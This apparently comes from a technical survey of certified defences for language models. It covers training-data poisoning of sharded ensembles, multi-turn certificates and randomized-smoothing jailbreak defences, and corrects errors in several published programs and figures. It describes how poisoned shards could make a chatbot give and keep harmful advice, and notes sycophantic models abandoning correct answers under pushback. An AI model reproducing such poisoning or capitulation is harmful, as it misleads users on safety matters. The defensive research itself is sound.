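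This program is closely related to Optimal Lobbying, a problem from voting research. A lobby can buy k voters and wants its preferred outcome in every one of several yes-or-no referendums. If the voters are shards and the referendums are two-class inputs, the question is whether one attack can flip every prediction. *On the Hardness of Bribery Variants in Voting with CP-Nets* (2014) reports that the problem is NP-complete.

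*On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* reports a stronger result, that the problem is complete for the class W[2] when the number of bought voters is treated as a parameter. Trying every set of r shards takes on the order of Gʳ steps, and this result implies that there is probably no algorithm for which the power of G stays fixed as r grows. The search is manageable when r is small, but each additional shard makes it much longer.

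### Splitting the test set into groups

Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by splitting the test inputs into small groups. They solve the program for each group with the attacker's full budget and add up the optima. The total is a sound upper bound on the damage, because no single attack can flip more predictions in a group than that group's optimum. If the group size is fixed, the computation grows linearly with the number of inputs.

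The result can be looser than the joint optimum because it allows a different attack on each group. In the example with three photos, putting all three in one group certifies one prediction. Putting photo 3 in its own group certifies none, because capturing model 3 flips the predictions for photos 1 and 2, while capturing model 1 or 2 flips the prediction for photo 3. With one prediction per group, the method is the same as certifying each prediction separately.

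### What the solver achieved

For the two-class tasks, splitting was unnecessary because Gurobi found the exact optimum within about 100 seconds. One task was to predict the outcome of a bank's marketing calls. With 20 models and a budget of one, separate certificates covered 9,599 of 10,000 predictions and the joint program covered 9,718, which reduced the number at risk by 30%, from 401 to 282. With a budget of five, the joint program reduced the number at risk by less than 5%. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger budget allows many more attacks, and one of them is likely to hit nearly all the weak predictions at once.

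On the image tasks, which have ten classes, the solver did not finish within the limit of two seconds per input. The table gives the number of certified predictions on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, out of 10,000:

| Budget, as a share of the shards | Separate certificates | Joint program, interrupted | Split into groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,221 | 8,393 | 8,694 |
| 15% | 6,067 | 6,204 | 6,686 |
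| 25% | 4,229 | 4,290 | 4,826 |
| 45% | 978 | 1,034 | 996 |

In three of these four rows, the grouped method gives a better certificate than the joint program, even though it should be looser. This is because the joint figures are the solver's bounds when it was interrupted, which are higher than the true optimum. At the 5% budget, the grouped result proves that no attack changes more than 1,306 predictions, while the interrupted joint run had ruled out only attacks that change more than 1,607. If the joint program had run to completion, it would have certified at least 301 more predictions.

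The constraint 10z ≤ gain shows one way the solver bound can be so loose. When the solver drops the whole-number requirement, it can set z to 0.4 for an attack that gains only four of the ten votes it needs. This counts as four tenths of a changed prediction, although the prediction has not changed. Over 1,000 such inputs, this adds 400 changes that no attack can produce. Having ten classes probably loosens the bound further, because the same captured votes count partially towards several rival classes, and those fractions can add up to a whole change.

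Branching removes the false credit, but it takes a long time when thousands of inputs depend on the same 50 variables. Chen and colleagues found that, without splitting the inputs into groups, the number of certified predictions on CIFAR-10 rose roughly with the logarithm of the solving time, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the time. A solver can often handle a small group exactly within the time limit, and on CIFAR-10 this usually mattered more than the extra freedom that splitting gives the attacker.

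The best group size depends on the budget. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, Chen and colleagues measured what share of the vulnerable inputs they could certify within the same time limit. At a 5% budget, groups of 75 did best, with about 18%, while groups of 200 reached only 8%. At 25%, groups of 100 did best, and at 35%, groups of 175. A strong attacker can flip nearly everything in a small group, so a larger group is necessary before the inputs start to compete for the budget. (These shares are lower than the main results imply. The 5% row of the table corresponds to about 27%, so the two experiments presumably differed in some setting.)

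Splitting doesn't always certify more predictions than the joint program. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, separate certificates left only 424 predictions at risk with 50 shards and a 5% budget. The interrupted joint program certified 9,726 predictions, and splitting certified 9,666. Both figures are sound, so a developer can compute both and keep the larger.

A much simpler method, checking every set of shards the attacker could capture, would have given exact results for the first row of the CIFAR-10 table. A 5% budget on 50 shards means capturing two or three of them, and there are only 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples. Recounting the votes on 10,000 inputs for every choice takes at most 196 million recounts, which is a modest computation. At a 10% budget there are about 2.1 million sets of five shards, which is still feasible. At 25% there are over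 120 billion sets of twelve, so a solver or a looser bound is needed. This calculation is not in the paper.

The CIFAR-10 figures also include predictions that are stable but wrong. Without an attack, the 50-shard ensemble classified 6,996 of the 10,000 images correctly. At a 5% budget, separate certificates guaranteed 6,305 correct predictions, the interrupted program 6,410 and splitting 6,490. Collective counting guarantees some correct predictions that separate certificates miss, but it cannot restore the accuracy the ensemble lost by training each model on a fiftieth of the data.

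### Other collective certificates

Collective certificates began with graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023, first appeared in 2021) considers an attacker who alters the graph after training. All the predictions depend on that one graph, but each change affects only nearby nodes. An attacker who wants to change predictions in distant parts of the graph therefore has to divide a limited number of changes between them.

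Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, consider an attacker who adds fake nodes to the graph. The exact integer program was so slow that they tested it with at most 12 fake nodes. For larger attacks they solved only the relaxed version, without branching. The resulting certificate is sound for the same reason as one from an interrupted run.

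On a citation graph of 2,110 papers with 140 fake nodes, separate certificates covered none of the target nodes, while the relaxed joint program covered 81% in about a minute. But with 20 fake nodes, separate certificates covered every target node and the joint program covered only 97%. An exact joint certificate would cover at least as many nodes as separate ones, so the shortfall comes from the relaxation. The paper recommends combining the two kinds of certificate, which adds little computation because both use the same model.

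Certification can also work without a solver if the attacker has few meaningfully different choices. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, certify classifiers that learn each category from a handful of labelled examples. They describe an attack only by how many examples it corrupts in each category. With five categories and at most four corrupted examples in total, there are 126 possibilities, and a computer can check them all. Their method certifies 100 inputs within seven seconds.

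On a set of small photographs, with a budget of four corrupted examples, the collective certificate guaranteed 94% accuracy, compared with 37% for an earlier method. Collective counting explains only part of that gain, because the earlier method uses a different classifier that ignores the names of the categories. The certificate could be tighter, because once the procedure has fixed how many corrupted examples belong to the predicted category, it counts the entire remaining budget toward each rival category, although the rivals have to share it.

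*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) includes the training process in the integer program, so it does not have to assume that changing one example gives the attacker control of a model. A sufficiently wide neural network behaves like a support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose training has a precise mathematical solution. The program uses the conditions for that solution as constraints and represents the attacker's choice of which labels to flip as yes-or-no variables. The method gives exact certificates, both individual and collective, but only for attacks on labels and only for networks wide enough for the equivalence to hold. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, it is practical for only a few hundred training examples, because the program must represent every labelled example rather than one vote per shard.

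## A mixed integer program over the turns of a conversation

A conversation is also a group of outputs that depend on the same poisoned dataset, so the collective approach should apply to it too. Ghitu and Wicker use this approach with their every-turn criterion. Under that criterion, the advice about bleach and ammonia counts as a successful attack only if the model maintains it after the user asks "Are you sure?" The attacker then has to win several votes with the same set of compromised shards, and an integer program can determine whether the attacker's budget is large enough.

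Their published program contains several errors, so it helps to have a correct one first.

### The program

Suppose that G shards vote in each of N turns, that one changed training example captures a shard, and that the attacker can capture up to K of them. Assume for now that the votes in each turn are fixed, whatever the model replied earlier. Let aⱼ equal 1 if the attacker captures shard j, and let zᵢ equal 1 if the harmful answer wins turn i. The program is:

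maximise z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N

subject to a₁ + a₂ + … + a_G ≤ K, with each a and z equal to 0 or 1,

and, for every turn i and every rival answer c,

(votes for the harmful answer − votes for c) + (captured shards that did not vote for the harmful answer) + (captured shards that voted for c) ≥ 1 − B(1 − zᵢ).

The left side is the harmful answer's lead over c after the attack, assuming every captured shard votes for the harmful answer. A shard taken from c adds two to this lead, because c loses a vote and the harmful answer gains one. If zᵢ is 1, the right side is 1, so the harmful answer must beat c by at least one vote. If zᵢ is 0, the constraint always holds as long as the constant B is large enough, and B = G + 1 always is.

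In Chen and colleagues' program, an attack on an input succeeds if any rival overtakes the original winner. In the multi-turn program, one specified answer has to beat all the others, so each rival needs its own constraint. The program is still small. With 20 shards and three turns, it has 23 variables and at most about 60 voting constraints, since 20 shards can vote for at most 20 different answers.

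Under the every-turn criterion, the attack succeeds only if the optimum is N. If the optimum is N − 1 or less, the conversation is certified at budget K. The solver can prove this before it finishes. The number of harmful turns is a whole number, so in a three-turn conversation an upper bound of 2.8 from the solver already shows that the attacker can make at most two turns harmful.

### Nine shards and three turns

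Here is an example with nine shards, in which every shard backs either the safe answer or the harmful one:

| | Shards for the safe answer | Shards for the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Turn 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Turn 3 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 8, 9 |

The safe answer wins each turn by five votes to four. Switching any one of its five votes to the other answer reverses the result, so the radius of each turn, and hence the per-turn minimum, is one. A per-turn certificate therefore cannot cover even one change to the training data.

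But no single shard supports the safe answer in all three turns. Only shard 5 supports it in both of the first two, and in the third it already supports the harmful answer. With a budget of one, the attacker can win at most two turns, for example the first and third by capturing shard 1. With a budget of two, the attacker can win all three by capturing shards 1 and 5. The every-turn radius is two, so the conversation is certified against one change.

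The constant B affects how quickly a solver finds the optimum. With B = 10, the relaxed problem at a budget of one has a value of 2.8, because it gives each turn most of its credit before the attacker has captured anything. With B = 2, the smallest valid constant here, the relaxed value is exactly 2, so the solver does not need to branch.

### How the gain depends on the criterion

The gain in this example disappears if the attacker needs only one harmful reply (the any-turn criterion), because capturing any one supporter of the safe answer is then enough. Under this criterion, a joint program can never improve on the smallest single-turn radius, since the attacker can use the whole budget on the weakest turn. The gain in this example also disappears if the attacker needs two harmful replies out of three.

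Under the every-turn criterion and with fixed votes, the radius is at least the largest single-turn radius and at most the sum of all the single-turn radii. For short conversations, it tends to be at the bottom of this range. With two answers, two turns and an odd number of shards, the radius always equals the larger of the two single-turn radii, so the joint program does not improve on that value.

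To see why, take 2g + 1 shards and two turns with radii r₁ and r₂, both at least one. The safe answer must have g + r₁ supporters in the first turn and g + r₂ in the second. Two groups of these sizes share at least r₁ + r₂ − 1 shards, which is at least the larger radius, so the attacker can win both turns by capturing only shards from the overlap. With an even number of shards, the one exception is when both turns start as ties and no shard backs the safe answer in both. Each turn then has a radius of one, but winning both takes two changes. This result is not in the paper. It covers the simplest form of Ghitu and Wicker's case, in which a user asks a question and then follows it with a single "Are you sure?"

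A third answer can change the result, as it did for the two-token phrase with seven models, where both radii were one but the attack took two changes. More turns can also raise the radius, though slowly. Suppose nine shards split five to four in every turn, as in the example. An attack that captures two shards fails only if both already back the harmful answer in some turn. Four shards back that answer in each turn, so each turn rules out at most six of the 36 possible pairs. It therefore takes at least six turns to rule out every pair, which the radius needs to reach three.

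Ghitu and Wicker describe the effect as diluting the attacker's budget across turns. This dilution depends on different shards supporting the safe answer in different turns. When turns are about the same question, mostly the same shards seem likely to support the safe answer, so a conversation that keeps returning to one dangerous answer may dilute the budget less than a batch of unrelated prompts.

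### The published program

For N prompts, Ghitu and Wicker maximise

(1/N) × the number of prompts i for which τᵢ ≤ ψᵢ₁ + ψᵢ₂ + … + ψᵢ_G.

Here ψᵢⱼ is the contribution of shard j. It is two if the attacker captures the shard and it had backed one of the leading rivals, one if it had backed some other answer, and zero if the attacker cannot use it. The margin τᵢ adds the votes that the harmful answer must gain to the votes that the leading rivals must lose, up to the level μ at which they meet:

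τᵢ = (μ − votes for the harmful answer) + the sum of (votes for b − μ) over the leading rivals b.

Their theorem states that if the optimum is A(K), at least ⌊N · A(K)⌋ prompts keep their original safe predictions under any attack within budget K. The checks below are not in the paper.

The optimum counts the wrong prompts, because a prompt enters the total when the captured shards cover its margin, which means that the harmful answer has won. A(K) is therefore the share of prompts that the attacker can flip, and the guarantee should be N minus the number of those prompts, as in Chen and colleagues' certificate. As printed, the theorem certifies no prompts when the attacker has no budget and all of them when the attacker controls every shard. The appendix has the same error in its program for stability, where a maximum over attacks is described as the minimum share of predictions that stay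 correct. The published results fall as the budget grows, so the code presumably does the subtraction.

The rule for which shards the attacker can use is also reversed. A shard contributes only if aⱼ ≥ Rⱼ, where aⱼ is the number of changes the attacker makes in that shard. The definition sets Rⱼ to 1 for shards that vote for the harmful answer and to K + 1, which the attacker can never reach, for all others. According to the proof, however, the attacker cannot exploit shards that already vote for the harmful answer. Under the printed rule, a harmful answer that starts with no votes could never win at any budget.

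After both corrections, a less visible problem remains: the margin sums quantities that should not be added together. Suppose 30 shards vote on a prompt. Two rivals have ten and nine votes, eleven other answers have one vote each, and the harmful answer has none. If the attacker captures the eleven shards that cast single votes, the harmful answer wins with eleven votes. But the formula gives μ = 7 and a margin of 7 + 3 + 2 = 12. The captured shards contribute one each, for a total of 11, which is less than 12, so the program counts this successful attack as a failure.

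This happens because every vote the harmful answer gains narrows the gap to both leading rivals, but the sum counts it only once. The program can also count a failed attack as a success. If the attacker moves seven votes from the rival with ten to the harmful answer, the sum is 14 and the program records a success, but the harmful answer has seven votes and the other rival still has nine. This error only makes the certificate looser, whereas a missed attack can make it false.

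Missing this attack would do no harm on a single prompt, because the attacker can also succeed by capturing only seven shards, four from the first rival and three from the second, and the program does count that attack. In a joint program, other prompts can force the attacker to use the original eleven shards. Suppose the budget is eleven and we add five prompts, on each of which 25 shards support the safe answer, four support the harmful one and one supports something else. Flipping any of these prompts takes the whole budget, because the attacker must capture eleven shards that support the safe answer. Let the original eleven shards support the safe answer on all five prompts, and let each of the other 19 support the harmful answer on at least one. Then only the original eleven can flip all five, and they also flip the first prompt. The corrected program still finds at most five flipped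 prompts out of six and certifies that one survives, although the attack flips all six.

The stability program has a similar gap because it considers only the runner-up. If nine shards split four, three and two among three answers, an attacker who captures the three shards voting for the runner-up can switch them to the third answer, which then wins by five votes to four. The program does not count this attack because those shards already vote for the runner-up and cannot add to its total. Chen and colleagues' original program checks every rival answer and would count it.

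The theorem's conclusion that the surviving prompts keep their original predictions is also too strong, because a validity certificate rules out only the harmful answer.

The threshold Rⱼ in the published version would be worth keeping, because it could record how many changes a shard withstands before its vote on a given prompt can change. Ghitu and Wicker always set it to one for a usable shard. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute larger thresholds for label flips and very wide networks, and conclude that progress depends on similar certificates for networks of ordinary width. If larger thresholds were available for language models, the same program would give larger radii with no change to the voting.

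### The reported results

Ghitu and Wicker tested their joint certificates on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset of paired replies that they also used for the backdoor tests. They split it into 20 shards and trained three models on each shard by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour one reply in each pair. To test validity, they treated the reply labelled helpful but potentially unsafe as the one to exclude.

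They report two measures. First-token validity is the share of prompts on which the attacker cannot make the model begin with the first token of the unsafe reply. The validity horizon is the average number of tokens before the attacker can induce the unsafe text. To be conservative, they assume the model has already written the opening of the unsafe reply and count any continuation of it as a failure.

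| | First token, budget 7: separate | First token, budget 7: joint | First token, budget 9: separate | First token, budget 9: joint | Horizon, budget 9: separate | Horizon, budget 9: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 82.57% | 100% | 54.78% | 99.00% | 9.21 | 22.85 |
| Gemma2-2B | 65.63% | 99.80% | 26.19% | 95.50% | 8.19 | 21.52 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 72.57% | 99.20% | 38.61% | 92.59% | 8.56 | 21.16 |

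At a budget of nine, the attacker controls almost half of the shards, and the joint program still appears to protect more than nine prompts in ten. The gains in stability are much smaller. The next table gives the share of prompts whose first token cannot change at all, and includes the run-off election, which certifies each prompt separately:

| | Budget 5: separate | Budget 5: joint | Budget 5: run-off | Budget 9: separate | Budget 9: joint | Budget 9: run-off |
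|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.21% | 71.57% | 96.33% | 45.54% | 46.28% | 62.01% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.23% | 54.42% | 90.62% | 9.60% | 9.43% | 42.41% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.41% | 70.00% | 94.79% | 22.54% | 22.12% | 53.86% |

Changing the voting rule improves stability far more than certifying the prompts jointly does. The joint program helps somewhat more with the length of the certified text. At a budget of one, it extends the stable opening of Qwen1.5-4B's replies from 6.30 tokens to 7.49, but run-off voting reaches 7.96.

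At a budget of nine, the joint figures for Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B are slightly lower than the separate ones. An exact joint program on the same prompts could not produce this, because a prompt that withstands every attack when tested alone also withstands the attack that is worst for the group. An interrupted solver could, but a difference in prompts would be a simpler explanation. All the separate figures for these two models, including those for other budgets, are fractions of 1,344 prompts, while the joint figures are fractions of 700 for Gemma2-2B and 800 for Qwen1.5-4B, which would be seven and eight batches of 100. The two rows probably cover different prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

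The joint horizons also need caution. With separate certificates, each prompt has its own longest certified opening, and the horizon is the average length of these openings. A joint certificate gives only the number of prompts that survive at each token position, and the worst attack may differ between positions. If 99% of prompts survive at each of 20 positions, a different 1% could fail at each, so only 80% are guaranteed to survive at all 20. Ghitu and Wicker describe their joint horizon for stability as an expectation-based proxy.

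### The validity figures are too high to be right

The validity gains grow with the budget, from zero at a budget of one for all three models to between 44 and 69 percentage points at nine. This is odd because, in the tests by Chen and colleagues, the advantage of joint certification mostly shrank as the budget grew. The stability figures at a budget of nine are consistent with that decline.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the separate and joint validity figures cannot both be right for similar prompts. At a budget of seven, 34% of the prompts for Gemma2-2B have no separate certificate. Ghitu and Wicker's formula implies that the leading answer on each of these has at most 14 of the 20 votes. Suppose an attacker captures nine shards at random and makes them all vote for the harmful token. The hardest case for the attacker is when the leading answer has 14 votes.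 The attack then succeeds if at least six of the nine captured shards come from those 14, because the leading answer is left with at most eight votes against nine. Of all possible choices of nine shards, 78% meet this condition.

On average, then, a random choice of nine shards flips at least 78% of the uncertified prompts, so the best choice flips at least as many. For Gemma2-2B, that is at least 27% of all prompts, so no sound joint certificate at a budget of nine could exceed about 73%, yet the paper reports 95.50%. The same calculation gives limits of about 86% for OLMo-1B and 79% for Qwen1.5-4B, compared with reported figures of 99.00% and 92.59%. Using different prompts for the two rows could move these limits by a few points, but is unlikely to explain gaps of 13 points or more.

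The reversed rule for usable shards would produce figures like the reported ones. It lets the attacker use only shards that already support the harmful token, and most prompts probably have few of those, so nearly every prompt would seem safe. If the validity code uses the reversed rule, the joint validity results are not certificates. The stability code probably doesn't use it, because that would have made the joint figures much higher than the separate ones.

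Repeating the experiment without a solver would settle the matter. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine shards out of 20, so checking every attack on a batch of 100 prompts takes about 17 million vote counts, which an ordinary computer can do easily. The paper does not name its solver or report solving times. Narang and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in July 2026, and no corrected version or published reply seems to have appeared since.

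### From a batch of prompts to a conversation

Even if the figures were correct, they would describe batches of 100 separate prompts, none of which was a reply to another. Robustness for a batch depends on how many prompts survive the attack. Under the every-turn criterion, a conversation is robust if at least one turn survives, so the useful statistic, which the paper doesn't report, would be the share of conversations in which the attacker cannot win every turn.

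As with the three photos, the certificate doesn't identify which turn survives, so a user who reads only the first reply has no guarantee.

The larger problem is that each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn, so the votes are not fixed. Suppose that in the nine-shard example, a harmful first reply causes shards 8 and 9 to vote for the harmful answer in turn 2. That answer then has six votes and wins the turn without any further attack. Capturing shard 1 also makes the replies in turns 1 and 3 harmful, so a single change now makes all three replies harmful. A certificate based on the original votes would wrongly rule this out.

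Whether models behave like this depends on what the user says next. If the user doesn't push back, a model tends to keep an answer that is already in the conversation. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, placed ready-made answers to short moral dilemmas in the conversation histories of frontier models and then asked for the answer again. When the planted answer was the one a model gives less often, the model returned to its usual answer only about half as often as it would have if it had ignored the history, and about 40% as often when the planted answer came with a written rationale. An untouched shard is in a similar position when it reads a reply chosen by the other shards' votes.

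By contrast, when a user pushed back by stating the opposite view fairly confidently, nine out of ten models abandoned their less usual answer 33 to 77 percentage points more often than without the remark. The wording of the remark made little difference. This supports the idea that questioning a poisoned answer makes an attack harder, at least if the untouched shards would normally give the safe answer.

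Smaller models correct themselves less readily. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) challenged two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on trivia questions, using remarks such as "Are you sure?" The models replaced a wrong answer with the right one in only 36 of 272 attempts (about 13%), and gave up a right answer for a wrong one over 40% of the time. The low correction rate probably exaggerates how well a poisoned answer would survive, because the models may never have learned the right answers to the questions they got wrong, whereas an untouched shard that would have warned against mixing bleach with ammonia has learned the right answer.

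The second figure matters because a challenge can overturn a safe reply as well as a harmful one, so a follow-up question may create a weakness that the first turn didn't have. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that, on a broad set of exam questions, seven frontier models changed their answers after a counterargument at rates from 17.5% to 97.3%. A developer therefore can't assume which way the votes will move, and has to collect them again for each altered history.

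### Counting the altered histories

The number of histories needed depends on the property. The easiest case is when the attacker must produce one exact harmful text in every turn and the user follows a fixed script. Every successful attack then leads to the same history, because every earlier reply is the harmful one. It is enough to show the shards the first question, the harmful reply and "Are you sure?", count their votes, add the second harmful reply and continue. With these votes, the program gives the exact every-turn radius under the usual assumption that one change captures a shard. Ghitu and Wicker already do this within a single reply, computing the validity of each token given the earlier tokens of the harmful text, but they do not mention it for their multi-turn program.

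If the harmful advice can take many forms, the number of histories grows quickly. With 100 harmful wordings per reply, three turns require votes on 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 histories. The number also grows quickly if the certificate has to give the number of turns that stay safe, because each sequence of safe and harmful replies needs its own votes. With two possible replies per turn, three turns involve seven histories and ten turns involve 1,023. With three possible replies per turn, ten turns involve 29,524 histories, and with 20 shards the models would have to write about 590,000 replies.

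An attacker with a limited budget can't cause every reply, so a method can skip the histories that the budget rules out. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. As with language models, each choice affects what the agent sees next. *COPA* trains separate policies on disjoint parts of the data and lets them vote on each action. For every situation, it then computes the set of actions that an attacker could make the vote produce.

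Their search starts from the path the agent follows without an attack. It raises the attack budget to the next value at which some new action becomes possible, adds a branch for that action, and follows each new path to its end. The lowest total reward on any path is a guaranteed minimum for that budget. They tested the method on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a driving simulation.

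In the basic form of voting, an action is possible if the attacker captures at least as many votes as the action's rivals would have to lose. The same count gives the correct validity radius for a single token. Wu and colleagues therefore published a correct test for targeted attacks, though for agents rather than text, four years before Ghitu and Wicker presented theirs as the first.

In the refund example, the set of possible words grows with the budget. The votes were ten for "five", six for "seven", three for "ten" and one for "thirty". With three captured shards, the attacker can choose between "five" and "seven". With four or five, "ten" is also possible. With six, even a word that started with no votes can win, so the attacker can choose any of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Even with three options per token, a 100-token reply has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible versions. Searching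 the tree is practical for an agent with a few actions or a chatbot with a short list of approved replies, but not for free text once the attacker can reach many branches.

The tree also ignores the limit that the integer program was meant to exploit, which is that the same captured shards must account for every turn. Wu and colleagues compute each set of possible actions with the full budget, so a path may need different captured shards at different steps. In the nine-shard example, a budget of one makes the harmful answer possible in every turn, so the tree includes a path on which all three replies are harmful, even though no single captured shard can produce it. A developer could rule out such paths by solving a small integer program for each path to check whether one set of K shards wins every vote along it, but only where the tree is small enough to list.

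The search relies on a deterministic environment, in which the same action always has the same consequence. In a conversation, the environment is the user. An innocent user who receives correct advice probably won't ask "Are you sure?", so the next message may depend on the reply. A certificate for a fixed script covers only users who follow it, and a certificate for real users would need a branch for every message they might send.

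Wu and colleagues also tried pooling the votes from several recent steps, so that one weak step would be harder to exploit. This raised the certified budgets in Freeway, where good actions tend to stay the same from one step to the next, but often lowered them in the other two environments. Pooling also made the calculation harder. They found a fast way to compute the smallest attack that changes the action at all, but proved that finding the exact set of actions the attacker could force is NP-complete. If a chatbot pooled its votes over several turns, determining whether an attacker could force a specific harmful answer would present the same difficulty.

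Another way to avoid the branching is to give each shard a private copy of the conversation that contains the user's messages and only that shard's own earlier replies. The shards would vote on complete replies, and the user would see the winner. If the user follows a script, a captured shard then cannot affect the other shards' inputs, so their votes in every turn are fixed and the integer program is exact without a tree. However, if a shard's reply lost the vote, its copy would not contain the reply the user saw. If the user then asked "Are you sure?", the shard would defend or withdraw its own earlier answer, which may not be the one the user is asking about.

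## Combining per-turn safety probabilities against an adversarial user

When the attacker is the user rather than someone who tampered with the training data, the guarantee is a probability. Computing it for a conversation requires a lower bound on the probability that a single turn is safe, and a rule for combining these bounds across turns.

### Randomising a single message

Many certificates for single prompts use randomized smoothing. The defender makes many random variants of a prompt, for example by hiding some of its words, and bases the decision on how the model treats all of them. An attacker who changes only a few words cannot affect the variants that hide those words.

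SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that if each of ten copies independently has an 80% chance of a safe reply, at least half of the replies are safe with probability 99.4%. But the per-copy probability in SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on the assumption that an attack string always fails once a certain number of its characters change.

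Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this assumption fails. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one attack's success rate fell gradually with the number of changed characters k, roughly as 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, so a little over 1% of attempts seem to succeed however many characters are changed. They replace the assumption with a failure rate fitted to measured attacks. This is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on those attacks, and a certificate must also cover untried ones.

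Stronger testing doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built an attack with full access to the defended system. Under this attack, four defences that use no randomness refused at most 2% of harmful requests, while randomised defences refused 62% to 88%. The randomness may only have made a successful attack harder to find, so they also computed a lower bound on the randomised defences' robustness.

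### The worst case as a knapsack problem

Chen, Wei and colleagues certify a detector that flags harmful messages. The system blocks a message if the detector flags more than a fixed share of the message's random variants.

Suppose the defender hides each word with probability one half, and the detector flags 80% of the variants of some harmful message. The attacker changes one word. Half of the variants hide that word, so the change doesn't affect them. In the worst case, the detector had flagged every variant that showed the old word and flags none that show the new one. This lowers the flagged share by 50 percentage points, so the detector still flags at least 30% of the variants.

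In general, if the defender hides each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens, a variant hides all the changes with probability βᵈ. If the flagged share was p_A before the attack, it is afterwards at least

p_A − (1 − βᵈ).

In the example, two changed words leave at least 5%, and three leave no guarantee.

The same bound is the solution of a knapsack problem, in which one chooses items with given weights and values. Each possible variant is an item whose weight is its probability under the original message and whose value is its probability under the altered one. The flagged variants must have a total weight of p_A, the share the defender measured. The worst detector consistent with this measurement flags the set of variants with the lowest total value.

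If the detector can give scores between 0 and 1, the solver may take fractions of variants. It sorts the variants by the ratio of value to weight and takes those with the lowest ratio first until the total weight reaches p_A. When the noise hides tokens, the ratio is 0 for variants that show a changed token and 1 for the others, which gives the formula above. Noise that replaces tokens with random ones gives more possible ratios, but the calculation stays small because only the changed positions matter.

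If the detector answers only yes or no, the solver must take each item whole, and the problem becomes a 0-1 knapsack, a simple kind of integer program. For example, a two-word message has four equally likely variants if each word is hidden with probability one half. If the detector flags at least 60% of them, it must flag at least three. Changing the first word alters two variants, so at least one of the four, or 25%, is still flagged. The fractional version guarantees only 10%. As a relaxation of the 0-1 problem, it is sound but can be looser. The general algorithm for the 0-1 version can take exponential time, and Chen, Wei and colleagues use the fractional version in all their certification experiments.

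Both bounds are tight if the defender knows only p_A about the detector, because some detector with that p_A does as badly as the bound allows. A real detector probably does better. The paper suggests proving this by adding measurements on other prompts as constraints, which would turn the knapsack into a larger linear or integer program without a simple solution.

### How much a single turn can guarantee

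On 50 harmful requests, a detector built from GPT-4o withstood an average of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the request. Based on the paper's annotation, a certificate consistent with human judgement could average at most 2.12 substitutions, because changing a few key words makes a short request harmless.

These results depend on a very low threshold. The system blocks a message if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of its variants, or about one in 22,000. With a threshold of 10%, the average certificate in a comparison of six configurations fell to zero. Computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight GPUs, with a million variants per request. A deployed system might also have to check tens of thousands of variants of every message to tell whether the flagged share exceeds the threshold.

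A low threshold suits a detector, because a few flagged variants are enough to block a message, but it doesn't help in bounding the probability that a reply is safe. Suppose the model replies to a variant that hides a quarter of the tokens, and every reply to such a variant of the original message is safe. If the user changes two tokens, the formula's lower bound on the probability of a safe reply is only 0.25², or about 6%.

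Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep a fixed number of tokens visible in each variant and fine-tune the model to handle the gaps. Their certificate requires the safe decision's lead over the harmful one to exceed 1 − 2h, where h is the probability that a variant shows none of the changed tokens. The correct threshold, which is not in the paper, is 2 − 2h, because each variant that shows a change can switch from safe to harmful, which both lowers the safe share and raises the harmful one.

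A three-word message shows the difference. It has three variants, each with two of the words visible. Suppose all three lead to a safe decision, so the lead is 1. If one word changes, h is ⅓, and the printed condition certifies the message because 1 is greater than ⅓. But the changed word is visible in two of the variants, and if both flip, the harmful decision wins two to one.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a related method that disturbs the prompt and then repairs it. All of these methods certify one prompt at a time.

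### A conversation as a decision process

Liu and colleagues call their method for whole conversations Multi-Turn Certified Robustness. It treats a conversation as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and what happens in that step. The state is a list of numbers that summarises the dialogue so far, and some states count as unsafe. In each turn, the attacker sees the state and picks a message within the edit limit, the language model randomly samples a reply, and the conversation moves to a new state.

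The k-turn safety probability is the lowest probability, over all the attacker's strategies, that the first k states are all safe. *Robust Critics* (2026) also models dialogue as a decision process with an adversary, but uses this model to guide the choice of replies and measures the benefit by testing.

A numerical summary can lose information that affects the next reply, so two conversations in the same state may not be equally safe. Using the full text as the state avoids this problem, and the product bound still holds.

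A conversation that starts in a safe state stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ, where p is the lowest probability, from any safe state, that the next turn is also safe. A 90% guarantee over ten turns requires p to be at least 0.9895, and over twenty turns at least 0.9948.

### A system where the product is exact

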